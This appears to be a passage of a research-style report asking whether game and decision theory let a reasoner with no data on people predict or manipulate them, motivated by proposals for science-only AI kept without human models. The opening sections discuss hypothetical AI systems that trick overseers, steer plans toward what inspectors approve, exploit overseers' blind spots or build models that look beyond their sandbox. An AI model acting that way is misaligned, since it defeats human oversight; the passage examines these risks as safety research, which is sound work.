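# Does Formal Theory of Agents Give Practical Skill at Predicting and Manipulating People?

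## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory and game theory are branches of mathematics about agents, meaning anything that holds beliefs, prefers some outcomes to others and makes choices. Decision theory deals with one agent in an uncertain world, and game theory with several agents whose choices affect one another. Mechanism design is the search for rules under which such agents will produce a desired result, and logicians have added formal models of what agents know about each other's knowledge. Together, these make up formal agent theory, which a student could master without observing people. Empirical social knowledge is what people learn about one another through observation rather than deduction. The question is how much someone with little empirical social knowledge would improve at predicting or influencing real people by learning formal agent theory. In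 this report, "conversion" means that improvement.

One line of argument in AI safety depends on how much formal theory of agents improves practical skill at predicting and manipulating people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a science-only AI, which he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what goes on inside a neural network) to check that the model considers nothing outside those problems. The aim is a system that lacks a human model, which is any internal representation that lets a system predict what people will do, believe or approve of. Hubinger reasons that such a system would be much less able to trick the people running it. It could still work on protein folding or nanotechnology, and he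 thinks the gains from such problems could exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI.

He is cautious about the rest. A model that considers only its sandbox could still build other models that consider what lies outside it, so the restriction is not enough by itself. People also could not use a science-only AI to help make other AIs safe, because its own safety comes from not thinking about humans at all. The world might end up with powerful new technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

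### Why keep an AI ignorant of people

Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argued for this kind of ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with people inspecting the plans before anything is built. If the AI has learned about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the AI could not have aimed to make it look good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have drifted towards plans that please inspectors, so the inspection is no longer an independent check.

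Their other worry is bugs. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A system that models people accurately is similar in design to one that uses the model against them, so a modest error could turn the first into the second. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system find the mistakes its overseers will make and the loopholes they will miss. One can also read the quotation as a point about how hard such systems are to inspect. It may be feasible to distinguish a system that is working on physics from one that is working on people, but it looks a good deal harder to tell whether a system models people to help them or to steer them, since most of the machinery is the same.

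The drawback of avoiding human models is that people lose oversight of the system's thinking. If they want to check how a system reasons, and not only whether its answers are right, they have to give it feedback on its reasoning. That feedback reveals which arguments convince them and which steps they accept without scrutiny, so a system that learns from it acquires some model of humans. If developers withhold the feedback, the system has to find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, and it may settle on one that nobody understands or would have approved. Both options are dangerous, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that a system without human models is harder to make useful, because most of what people want from an AI concerns people, and nobody quite knows how to specify such tasks to a system that does not model them.

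Both sides of that exchange tend to assume that a system with no training on people will be bad at handling them. But mathematics and computer science include the study of agents. Mathematicians study bargaining, threats, bluffing and auctions, and computer scientists study what agents know about what other agents know. Developers could remove all of this from the training data, but a system able to do original mathematics could presumably rebuild the basics. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. Whether any of this undermines the proposal depends on what a system can do with formal agent theory. One game is enough to introduce most of the theory's vocabulary.

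### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised this game in 1994 to challenge economists' narrow view of rational behaviour, and he explains it in *The Traveler's Dilemma* in Scientific American. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete, and its manager doesn't know what they cost. He asks each traveller to write down, without conferring, a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, he pays each of them that amount. If they differ, he treats the lower number as the true price. He pays the traveller who wrote it that number plus 2, and the other traveller that number minus 2.

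Here is what Lucy receives, in dollars, for a few of the possible claims.

| Lucy's claim | Pete claims 100 | Pete claims 99 | Pete claims 98 | Pete claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 0 |
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 96 | 0 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Treating the dollars in the table as utilities assumes that Lucy cares only about her own money, not about Pete's welfare or the embarrassment of looking greedy. We can't use the mathematics to check this assumption.

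A belief is a set of probabilities over what the other player might do. Lucy can use these to work out the expected utility of each claim, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. Suppose she is sure that Pete will write either 100 or 2, and gives 2 a probability of q. The expected utility of claiming 99 is then 101(1 − q), and that of claiming 2 is 4(1 − q) + 2q. Claiming 99 is better until q passes 97/99, so she should write 99 unless she is about 98 per cent certain that Pete will write 2.

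A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other players do. If she is unsure what they will do, it is the choice with the highest expected utility given her belief. If Lucy knows Pete's number and it is 3 or more, her best response is to undercut him by one dollar. That earns her a dollar more than his number, whereas matching him or going two below earns her only his number. If Pete writes 2, Lucy can't undercut him, so her best response is also 2.

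A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. It takes only a few lines to find the one in this game:

1. Suppose Pete's equilibrium claim is some number t greater than 2. Lucy's best response is t − 1.
2. For the pair to be an equilibrium, t must also be Pete's best response to t − 1. But his best response to t − 1 is t − 2, or 2 if Lucy has already reached the bottom. In neither case is it t.
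3. So no claim above 2 can belong to an equilibrium. If both write 2, either one who switches to a higher number gets 0 instead of 2, and neither has reason to move.

Allowing the players to randomise doesn't change the result. If the highest number that either of them ever writes is above 2, whoever writes it would do better to replace it with a lower one.

That derivation shows where the players would have no reason to move, but not how they would get there. To explain that, game theorists appeal to common knowledge of rationality. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a picnic. Several diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is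 messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. If there are two, neither wipes at the first ring. Each then reasons that if the other had been the only messy one, that person would have seen only clean faces and wiped at once. Both conclude that they are messy too, and wipe at the second ring. With k messy diners, it takes k rings. When there are two or more, everyone can see that somebody is messy before the cook speaks, but his announcement makes it common knowledge.

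Suppose it is common knowledge that Lucy and Pete are both rational, in the sense that each plays a best response to some belief about what the other will write. If Lucy thinks there is any chance that Pete will write 99 or 100, then 99 is better for her than 100. If she is sure he will write less than 99, she does better by matching the highest number she thinks he might write. So a rational Lucy never writes 100. Pete knows she is rational, so he rules out 100 for her, and the same argument then rules out 99, then 98, and so on. Game theorists call this iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) confirms that in this game it eliminates every claim except 2.

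Ruling out 100 requires only that a player be rational. Ruling out 99 also requires believing that the other player is rational, and ruling out 98 also requires believing that the other player believes the same. The last number ruled out is 3, the ninety-eighth deletion, which requires ninety-seven layers of belief.

In most games, common belief in rationality narrows the choices less than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that it guarantees only that players choose something that survives the elimination, and often many choices survive. Reaching a Nash equilibrium generally requires further assumptions. Halpern and Pass, in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), object that Nash equilibrium implicitly assumes players know each other's strategies, which seems unreasonable when they meet only once. They propose a different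 formal rule, in which a player works out the most that each claim could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, keeps the claims for which that figure is smallest, and repeats the process assuming the other player has done the same. With a bonus of 2, the first pass leaves claims of 96 to 100 and the second leaves only 97.

Two respectable pieces of mathematics, applied to the same game, therefore give different answers, 2 and 97. Scientific American reports that most people write 100 or something close to it, and most of the professional game theorists who once played the game for money also avoided 2. A solution in game theory can be a recommendation to rational players or a prediction of what actual players will do. The traveler's dilemma mainly casts doubt on 2 as a prediction, and doesn't refute its derivation. Basu thinks the game also casts doubt on 2 as a recommendation, since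 two players who ignore the logic get nearly $100 each and two who follow it get $2 each.

### Predicting, choosing well, and changing minds

The word "manipulate" runs together three skills, and formal agent theory may help with them to very different degrees.

Predicting a choice means saying in advance what Pete, or a thousand people like him, will write, and anyone who expected 2 would do badly.

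Choosing well against a person means picking the claim that earns Lucy the most, which can be much easier than predicting what the person will do. Suppose she knows nothing about people and treats all 99 of Pete's possible claims as equally likely. Raising her own claim from s to s + 1 earns her one more dollar against each of the 99 − s claims above s + 1, costs her one dollar if Pete writes s + 1, and costs her two if he writes s. Raising therefore pays as long as s is below 96, and she ends up indifferent between 96 and 97. Her assumption is a poor forecast, because people's claims cluster near the top, but it works well enough for choosing a claim in this game. Some games require no model of people at all. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Nobody can outguess a player who picks heads or tails at random with equal chances,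 though this player also gains nothing from an opponent's weaknesses. Picking at random here is a minimax strategy, which secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game.

The skill Kumar and Garrabrant fear most is changing what a person believes or does. Lucy might talk Pete into writing 100 so that she can write 99. The airline manager might raise the bonus and see what happens to the claims. The cook at the picnic gets the diners to clean their faces by saying aloud something they all knew, and in this case formal theory does explain why the words work. But the explanation assumes that the diners reason perfectly, trust the cook and trust each other's reasoning, so a real cook might do better to point at the dirty faces.

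In practice, someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A forecaster can be right about Pete's number and have no way to change it. Someone who sets the rules can push behaviour in a known direction without being able to predict where any one person will end up. Evidence that theory helps with one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a program's wins against people in a zero-sum game may show only that it can choose well.

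### Two positions, and what would count for each

On one view, formal agent theory can predict almost nothing about people without social data. The mathematics takes utilities and beliefs as inputs, and even when these are fixed, it often allows several answers. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store with four floors. Meeting on any floor is an equilibrium, since each spouse does best by going where the other goes, and nothing in the structure of the problem favours one floor. In the picnic entry's version, they find each other at the coffee bar because each knows that the other loves cappuccino. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic game theory, which beliefs the players rule out depends on a context of history and conventions that lies outside the mathematical description of the game. Even when the theory gives a single answer,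 as it does for Lucy and Pete, that answer can be wildly wrong about what people do. If this view is right, training in game theory should add little to anyone's forecasts of real behaviour, models fitted to data should beat equilibrium predictions by a wide margin, and the practical successes of game theory should turn out to rest on information about the people involved.

People who hold the opposing view agree that there are gaps but don't think the gaps protect anyone. Theory shows which quantities are missing, and there may be only a few: what this person wants, what she expects, and how many steps ahead she reasons. Someone who knows what to look for can learn a lot from a few observations. Reasoning alone might even fill some of the gaps. A reasoner who had never met a human could notice that the claim of 2 rests on ninety-seven layers of belief about belief, suspect that no creature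 with limited time thinks that way, and discard the prediction before seeing any data. A correct forecast about unfamiliar people, made from theory alone, would support this view. So would a program that learned without human examples and still does well with human partners, whose habits it has to accommodate. A case where someone worked out facts about human behaviour from indirect scraps, and then used them to influence people, would be stronger evidence.

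Most of the available evidence concerns human experts, and it is hard to apply to an AI. A game theorist who forecasts what people will do has lived among people all her life and can ask what she would do herself. Her results measure what theory adds to ordinary social knowledge, so if it adds little, that may be because she already knew most of what she needed. A science-only AI would start without that knowledge and without a human mind of its own to consult, which should make it worse at forecasting than she is. It might also reason far better than she does, but experiments on game theorists can't show how much that would compensate.

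## What a formal model leaves open about people

The airline manager's rules for Lucy and Pete specified most of what a game theorist needs: two players, ninety-nine possible claims and a payment for every pair of claims. Few real conflicts have such complete rules. In *Economic Fables*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein lists what a modeller has to specify to turn a story into a game: who the players are, what each of them can choose, what happens for each combination of choices, and how each player ranks those results. To predict what somebody will do, the modeller also has to know what the players believe about each other and, if the game has several equilibria, which one they expect.

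### A pay dispute at a hospital

Suppose a hospital's nurses have asked for a raise. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used a real dispute of this kind, in which angry nurses went on strike, but this example uses invented numbers to make the mechanics easier to see.

Each nurse earns $1,000 a week. The managers make a final offer of a 3 per cent raise on a 100-week contract. If the nurses refuse, they will strike for four weeks without pay, and everyone expects the strike to end with a 5 per cent raise. Striking would cost each nurse $4,000 in wages and bring in an extra $20 a week, or about $2,000 over the contract. If the nurses care only about money, they will sign, because a strike would leave each of them about $2,000 worse off.

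Suppose instead that the hospital gave its administrators 6 per cent last month, and each nurse would give up $2,500 rather than accept half as much, 3 per cent. The nurses now consider themselves $500 better off striking, so they walk out. Both guesses about the nurses are reasonable, but they lead to opposite predictions. Managers who guess wrong either get a strike they could have avoided or pay 5 per cent to nurses who would have accepted 3.

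Identifying the players and their possible moves in a pay dispute requires observing the people involved, whereas the rules of chess or a sealed-bid auction specify both. The model treats the nurses as one player, but their union has leaders who want to be re-elected and members with mortgages to pay, and they may not want the same thing. The hospital may also depend on a ministry that would rather have a strike than set a precedent.

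Reasoning does better at identifying options. A clever outsider could list things the nurses might do short of a strike, such as refusing overtime or resigning and coming back through an agency, and the list might be longer than the nurses' own. The extra options can make a model less accurate, because the nurses may never consider them. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that a good model describes the relevant factors as the players perceive them, and people overlook a lot. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, describes an experiment in which two people bargained for up to three rounds over a sum that shrank each time one of them turned down an offer. The best opening offer depends on the sums available in rounds two and three, which players could see only by opening boxes on a screen. In 19 per cent of trials they never looked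 at the sum for round two, so they were not considering the whole game the experimenters had designed.

A science-only AI could presumably work out the consequences of each choice that depend on accounts and law, but the length of a strike depends on when people give in.

### What the players value and believe

Formal agent theory can represent any consistent set of preferences, so no one can learn from it which set the nurses have. Rubinstein complains that game theorists usually assume, by convention, that each player wants as much money as possible, and then report the result as what game theory predicts.

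The ultimatum game is the standard test of that convention. A proposer offers a stranger part of $100, and if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. Theorists analyse it with perfect equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium for games played in sequence, which requires the responder to choose the best reply to every possible offer. If both players want only money, the responder accepts any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing, and the proposer keeps at least $99. Rubinstein asked about 12,300 people, most of them students, what they would offer. About 49 per cent said exactly $50, and 12 per cent said $1. When he asked 8,100 people whether they would accept $10, 63 per cent said yes.

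No money changed hands in those surveys, but paid experiments gave similar results. Camerer reports that people reject offers below 20 per cent of the total about half the time, and that experimenters have replicated the basic result in several countries, with stakes of up to two months' wages. He also reports Sally Blount's finding that people were more willing to accept the same uneven split when a chance device had produced it than when a proposer who stood to gain had chosen it. A modeller therefore needs to know more than how the nurses rank the possible raises, because they may accept 3 per cent from a nearly bankrupt hospital but be insulted by 3 per cent from a rich one.

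Beliefs are no easier to deduce. A player can be rational in the theorist's sense without having sensible beliefs about the other players. Theorists often add the economist John Harsanyi's common prior assumption, which is that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only because they later learn different things. If that were true of people, a reasoner could infer much of what they believe by working out what each of them has seen.

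Camerer and his colleague Dan Lovallo tested how people's confidence in their own skill affects their decision to enter a market. Fourteen people each chose whether to enter. In one version, the six highest-ranked entrants would share $50 and every other entrant would lose $10, so winnings and losses would cancel out with eleven entrants. The number who entered was typically one or two below the break-even point when ranks were assigned at random, but one or two above it when a trivia quiz would decide the ranks, and the average entrant then lost money. The players correctly forecast that too many would enter, but thought that they themselves were better than average. Similarly, a hospital and a union that are both confident of outlasting the other can end up in a strike that neither would choose if they shared one estimate of their chances.

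### The folk theorem

Even if the modeller gets all of this right, the game may have many equilibria. It usually does when the same parties meet repeatedly, as a hospital and its nurses do.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each.

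Now suppose they play repeatedly, with a nine in ten chance of another round after each one. The game lasts ten rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last. Both players intend to follow some pattern of play, and to defect for ever if either departs from it. If the pattern is always to cooperate, each expects 30 points in total. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 points, then 1 in each of an expected nine further rounds, for a total of 14. Neither player gains by defecting, so this is an equilibrium. The same threat can also sustain very different patterns.

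| Pattern of play | Row's expected total | Column's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| They take turns defecting, Row first | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Column always cooperates, Row defects in every odd round | 40.5 | 14.2 |
| Row always cooperates, Column defects in every odd round | 14.2 | 40.5 |

Given what Row will do, Column can't gain by abandoning an arrangement that gives Column 14.2 and Row 40.5. If Column refuses in the first round, both defect from then on and Column expects only 10. If Column waits for a round in which both are supposed to cooperate and cheats there, the gain is 5 plus 9, or 14, against 15.8 for carrying on.

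The folk theorem generalises this to any two-player game repeated with no known end. Any pair of average payoffs per round that the players could produce by some pattern of play can arise in equilibrium, provided both players care enough about future rounds and each gets more than the lowest level to which the other can hold them. In this prisoner's dilemma that lowest level is 1, since a player who always defects can't get less. Row's average can therefore be anything from just above 1 to just below 4.33, and so can Column's. On a graph of all achievable pairs of averages, the pairs the theorem permits fill two thirds of the area.

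If both players know which round is last, the prediction changes. Both would defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, leaving only constant defection. The prediction for two people who deal with each other for years can therefore also depend on whether they think they know when their dealings will end.

### Focal points

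People settle on one equilibrium out of many, often without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling made this central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that players look for a clue on which their expectations can converge, something each expects the other to expect. Theorists now call the choice it picks out a focal point. The clue may lie in an option's name, its position or a precedent, none of which appears in a table of payoffs. Schelling concluded that no one can find these shared expectations by formal deduction alone, any more than one can prove that a joke has to be funny, so one has to observe what people find obvious.

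Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested how well people do this. They gave two groups the same open questions, such as "Name any flower". People in one group could answer however they liked. Each person in the other group had to try to match the answer of an unknown partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the instructions and some of the results as percentages.

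| Question and answer | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Flower: rose | 35.2 | 66.7 |
| Colour: red | 33.0 | 58.9 |
| Colour: blue | 38.6 | 27.8 |
| Year: 1990 | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| Positive number: 1 | 4.5 | 40.0 |
| Positive number: 7 | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Two strangers who answered freely would name the same flower about one time in six, compared with nearly one time in two for strangers trying to match each other. People matched more often partly by setting aside their own first thoughts. Blue was the most common colour among those answering freely, but most of those trying to match chose red. The most common number likewise changed from 7 to 1.

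A reasoner who knew no people might have chosen 1, which stands out mathematically as the smallest positive number. It might also have chosen 1990 if it knew the date, since that was probably the year of the experiment. It is hard to see how it would arrive at roses, or at heads, which Camerer reports that 87 per cent of people chose over tails when trying to match. Even the choice of 1 is open to an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, which Geurts sets out. She argues that an option's standing out gives me no reason to choose it unless I expect you to choose it, and you are in the same position, so deduction alone gives neither of us a reason to choose it. Geurts answers that people reason only so far and that a rational player should take this into account, but a player learns how far they reason by watching them.

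Players can also take a clue from the order of moves, even when they learn nothing about each other's choices. Camerer describes a game in which two players, Row and Column, can each insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. When they chose at the same time, a little over 60 per cent of players on each side insisted. In another version, both knew that Row had moved first, but Column didn't know what Row had chosen. Now 88 per cent of Row players insisted and 70 per cent of Column players yielded. In the usual mathematical treatment, the order of moves should matter only if it changes what somebody knows.

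The hospital's negotiators have focal points too, such as last year's settlement or the raise at the hospital across town. But experimenters have found that people coordinate on a label much less reliably when they want different outcomes, as the two sides in a pay dispute do. A modeller who knows every precedent may still not know which one both sides will treat as obvious.

### Rubinstein's and Shubik's doubts

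Rubinstein goes further than saying that some inputs are missing. In his 1991 paper, he treats game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and denies that it attempts to predict behaviour. He compares it with logic, which doesn't make anyone truthful or help a judge reach a just decision. In *The best books on Game Theory*, an interview with Roell, he says he has never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. He accepts that some game theorists give excellent advice, but attributes this to their being clever and down-to-earth. That makes his claim rather hard to refute, because he can always credit a success to the adviser rather than the theory.

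His survey figures are better evidence. In his version of the traveler's dilemma, claims run from $180 to $300 and the bonus is $5. Of more than 13,000 people, 20 per cent chose the equilibrium claim of $180, which can never earn more than $185. A claim of $298 or $299 would have earned $262 on average against the same people. Among students in game theory courses, 23 per cent chose $180, compared with 14 per cent of audiences at his public lectures. If the courses caused the difference, learning the theory made those students less skilled in practice. In the ultimatum game, he estimates that at least three quarters of people would refuse $1, so a proposer who made that textbook offer would average less than $25, compared with nearly $50 for offering an equal split.

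That comparison is limited evidence, because students and lecture audiences differ in other ways and the questions were hypothetical. It is also odd to use the $262 against the theory, because Rubinstein used game theory to find it, by calculating the best response to data on what people do. The students went wrong by assuming that everyone else would play the equilibrium.

The economist Martin Shubik had narrower doubts. In a 1975 passage that Green quotes, he called the assumptions behind formal game theory "peculiarly rationalistic". The theory assumes that players compute accurately with almost no effort, know everything about their environment, perceive it perfectly, and have well-defined goals that stay fixed while they play. Shubik thought such a theory might suit chess or backgammon and could help approximate a market, but he doubted that it could capture a family quarrel or the bargaining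 over a treaty. The nurses' dispute has much in common with a family quarrel. A capable AI might come closer than people do to computing accurately with little effort, but that wouldn't make the assumptions any truer of the nurses it was trying to predict.

### What theory can do without a forecast

Defenders of the theory can accept nearly all of this. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) points out that people can use a theory to make predictions or merely to criticise someone's reasoning, and that its interpretation can change with the context in which they use it. A model that can't forecast the strike may still help someone reason better when trying to forecast it.

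In the nurses' case, the model replaces a vague question about mood with a fairly precise one, whether rejecting the offer is worth more than $2,000 to each nurse. An adviser who has done the sum knows to ask about the administrators' raise and can ignore a grievance worth $200. The traveler's dilemma has a similar threshold. Undercutting a partner who claims $300 gains $4. Rubinstein notes that a pair of $300 claims is therefore a Nash equilibrium if both players would give up more than $4 to avoid profiting at the other's expense. The business strategists Barry Nalebuff and Adam Brandenburger, whom Green also quotes, claim more generally that game theory exposes aspects of a situation that people would otherwise have ignored.

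Theory can also rule out some behaviour, but only reliably if the modeller has correctly identified what people value. The folk theorem allows many outcomes, but it excludes any lasting arrangement in which a player's payoff averages less than 1. No one maximising money would claim $300, yet 45 per cent of Rubinstein's respondents did.

Formal theory can also mispredict how people respond to incentives. Rubinstein asked people to imagine running a chain of coffee shops and choosing one of seven identical apartment blocks in a row, where residents will go to the nearest shop. With two chains, the only equilibrium has both in the middle block, and about 68 per cent of 8,100 people chose it. With three, the theory implies that only 20 per cent should choose the middle, with 40 per cent choosing each of the blocks next to it, but 43 per cent still chose the middle. The theory correctly predicted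 that fewer people would choose the middle but overestimated the drop. Even the success with two chains may be partly luck, since Rubinstein thinks people instinctively favour the middle of a row, and with three chains those who chose the middle answered faster than those who chose the blocks near it.

Rubinstein's treasure hunt is the clearest example of what theory and observation each contribute. One player hides a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other may open one box. The hider's minimax strategy, as in matching pennies, is to choose each box with equal probability, which keeps the treasure safe 75 per cent of the time. Rubinstein found that only 11 per cent of seekers opened the box on the far left, so a hider who knew this could raise the figure to 89 per cent. He considers the finding useful but unrelated to game theory, and adds that if both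 sides had read his results he would have no idea what to advise. But the hider can still choose at random in that case, and the treasure will be safe 75 per cent of the time whatever the seeker has read.

The treasure hunt is a zero-sum game, and most dealings between people aren't. Outside such games, the case for theory depends on how many facts about people a reasoner lacks and whether the reasoner would know which facts those are. Camerer discusses a simple way to model players who care about each other. Player 1's utility becomes v(x₁) + a·v(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two players' payoffs, v is the value of a payoff, and a is positive for sympathy and negative for envy. This adds only one fact to learn about each person, the value of a. Blount's result shows that this isn't enough, because people treat the same split differently depending on who caused it.

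The economist Matthew Rabin had already proposed a model in 1993 in which a is positive towards someone who has been kind and negative towards someone who has been mean. It implies that people will reject an uneven split less often when a chance device chooses it than when a person does, as Blount then found. This is a success for theory, but Rabin knew about resentment before he wrote any equations. A reasoner who had never met a person could easily write the formula with a in it, but would have had less reason to guess that a changes sign when somebody feels cheated.

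## Predicting what people choose: equilibrium and fitted models

Experiments can show how often equilibrium needs modifications like Rabin's, and it helps to start with games where equilibrium gives only one prediction.

### Goeree and Holt's pairs of games

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) had people play pairs of games. In the first game of each pair, people behaved much as equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then changed the payoffs in a way that should not have affected a player following the equilibrium, but people played very differently.

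One pair used the traveler's dilemma, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. The bonus for the lower claim and the penalty for the higher one were both 180 cents in one version and 5 cents in the other. Claiming a cent less than the other player pays in both versions, so the reasoning that led Lucy and Pete to 2 leads to 180 in both. With the large bonus, about 80 per cent of people claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small bonus, about the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280. Someone who had run only the large-bonus version might have concluded that people carry out the whole chain of reasoning.

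Another set used matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium each player chooses each option half the time, and people did roughly that. If Row's payoff for Top and Left rises from 80 to 320, Row should still choose Top half the time in equilibrium, because Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs haven't changed. Column's mixture should change instead. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q), which gives q = 1/8. In the experiment nearly every Row player chose Top, and most Column players anticipated this and chose Right. The equilibrium prediction was therefore about right for Column but badly wrong for Row.

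### Limited steps and noisy choices

The level-k model assumes that players reason only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and modellers usually assume that this player picks at random. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. According to Camerer, people instinctively look only one or two levels into problems that permit many more.

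Both of Goeree and Holt's results follow from this model with little calculation. A level-1 Lucy treats all of Pete's claims as equally likely, as she did in the earlier calculation with a $2 bonus. Here, raising her claim from s to s + 1 increases her expected payoff if 300 − s − 2R is positive, where R is the bonus in cents. With a bonus of 5, she gains by raising her claim until it reaches 290. With a bonus of 180, she never gains by raising it, so she claims 180. Four more steps of reasoning would lower the claim of 290 only to about 286. In the altered matching pennies game, a level-1 Row player expects 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom, so chooses Top. A level-2 Column player expects Top and chooses Right.

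These calculations use no measurements of people, which counts against the view that theory has almost no content without social data. But they depend on choices that the mathematics leaves open. A theorist could equally have given players a thousand steps of reasoning, or assumed a level-0 player who always names the highest number. Economists settled on a few steps and a level-0 player who chooses at random after equilibrium predictions failed in laboratory experiments.

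Level-k players still compute perfectly at each step, and real people make mistakes. Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for this by making better choices more likely without making them certain. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, write the probability of choosing A over B as

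p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

where EU is expected utility and η measures how sharply the player responds to differences in it. If η is 0, the player tosses a coin. As η grows, the player gets closer to always playing the best response. With η at 0.1, an advantage of 10 points makes A the choice 73 per cent of the time, and an advantage of 30 points makes it the choice 95 per cent of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose in this noisy way and both correctly expect the other to.

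This suggests another reason why the bonus matters in the traveler's dilemma. If Pete claims 300 cents and the bonus is 5, Lucy gains only 4 cents by claiming 299 instead of 300, and many people won't notice or care. With a bonus of 180, she gains 179. People make more mistakes when they lose little by them, and a player who expects high claims from others has a reason to claim high too. Nash equilibrium depends only on which choice is better, not on how much better it is.

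The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changes level-k in a different respect. It seems odd for a level-3 player to think that everyone else is at exactly level 2. In their model the share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player believes that the others are spread over all the levels below k, in the right proportions relative to one another. The single number τ then describes the whole population, and the three economists found that a value of about 1.5 fits many games reasonably well.

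### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and then further towards 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

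Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy make different predictions. The table uses τ = 1.5 and assumes level-0 players pick at random, so their picks average 50.

| Level | Share of people | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 and above | 7% | 9.9 or less | 22.8 or slightly less |

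A level-2 player's guess shows how the last column is calculated. There are 22 level-0 players for every 33 at level 1, so she expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. She therefore expects an overall average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. Working through all the levels gives a group average of about 33.5 and a winning guess of about 22.

For *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel had groups of students play this game. Their first-round guesses averaged about 37, and many were near 33 or 22, the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning. The target was therefore about 24 or 25. A guess of 22 would have been close, but a player who trusted the equilibrium would have missed by more than 20 points.

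So knowing one measured number turns a bad loss into a good chance of winning, and a rough measurement is enough. If τ were 1, the winning guess would be about 25, and if τ were 2, it would be about 20. Nagel's average corresponds to a τ a little above 1. Someone who knew only that people take between one and two steps on average would have done almost as well as someone who knew the exact figure. This doesn't show that a reasoner could learn that much without observing anyone, but doing so would be much easier than deducing all of human psychology.

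The game is a favorable test of this approach because its rules are simple, everybody wants the same thing, and nobody has a reason to be offended. One number can predict much of what people choose because so many other facts about them don't affect their choices here.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

Results from individual games can't show how good a theory is overall, because someone can always find a game where it predicts well or badly. Raw accuracy over many games isn't enough either, because if people split evenly between two options, even a perfect theory will be wrong about half of them.

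Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by comparing a theory with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. Their measure is

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

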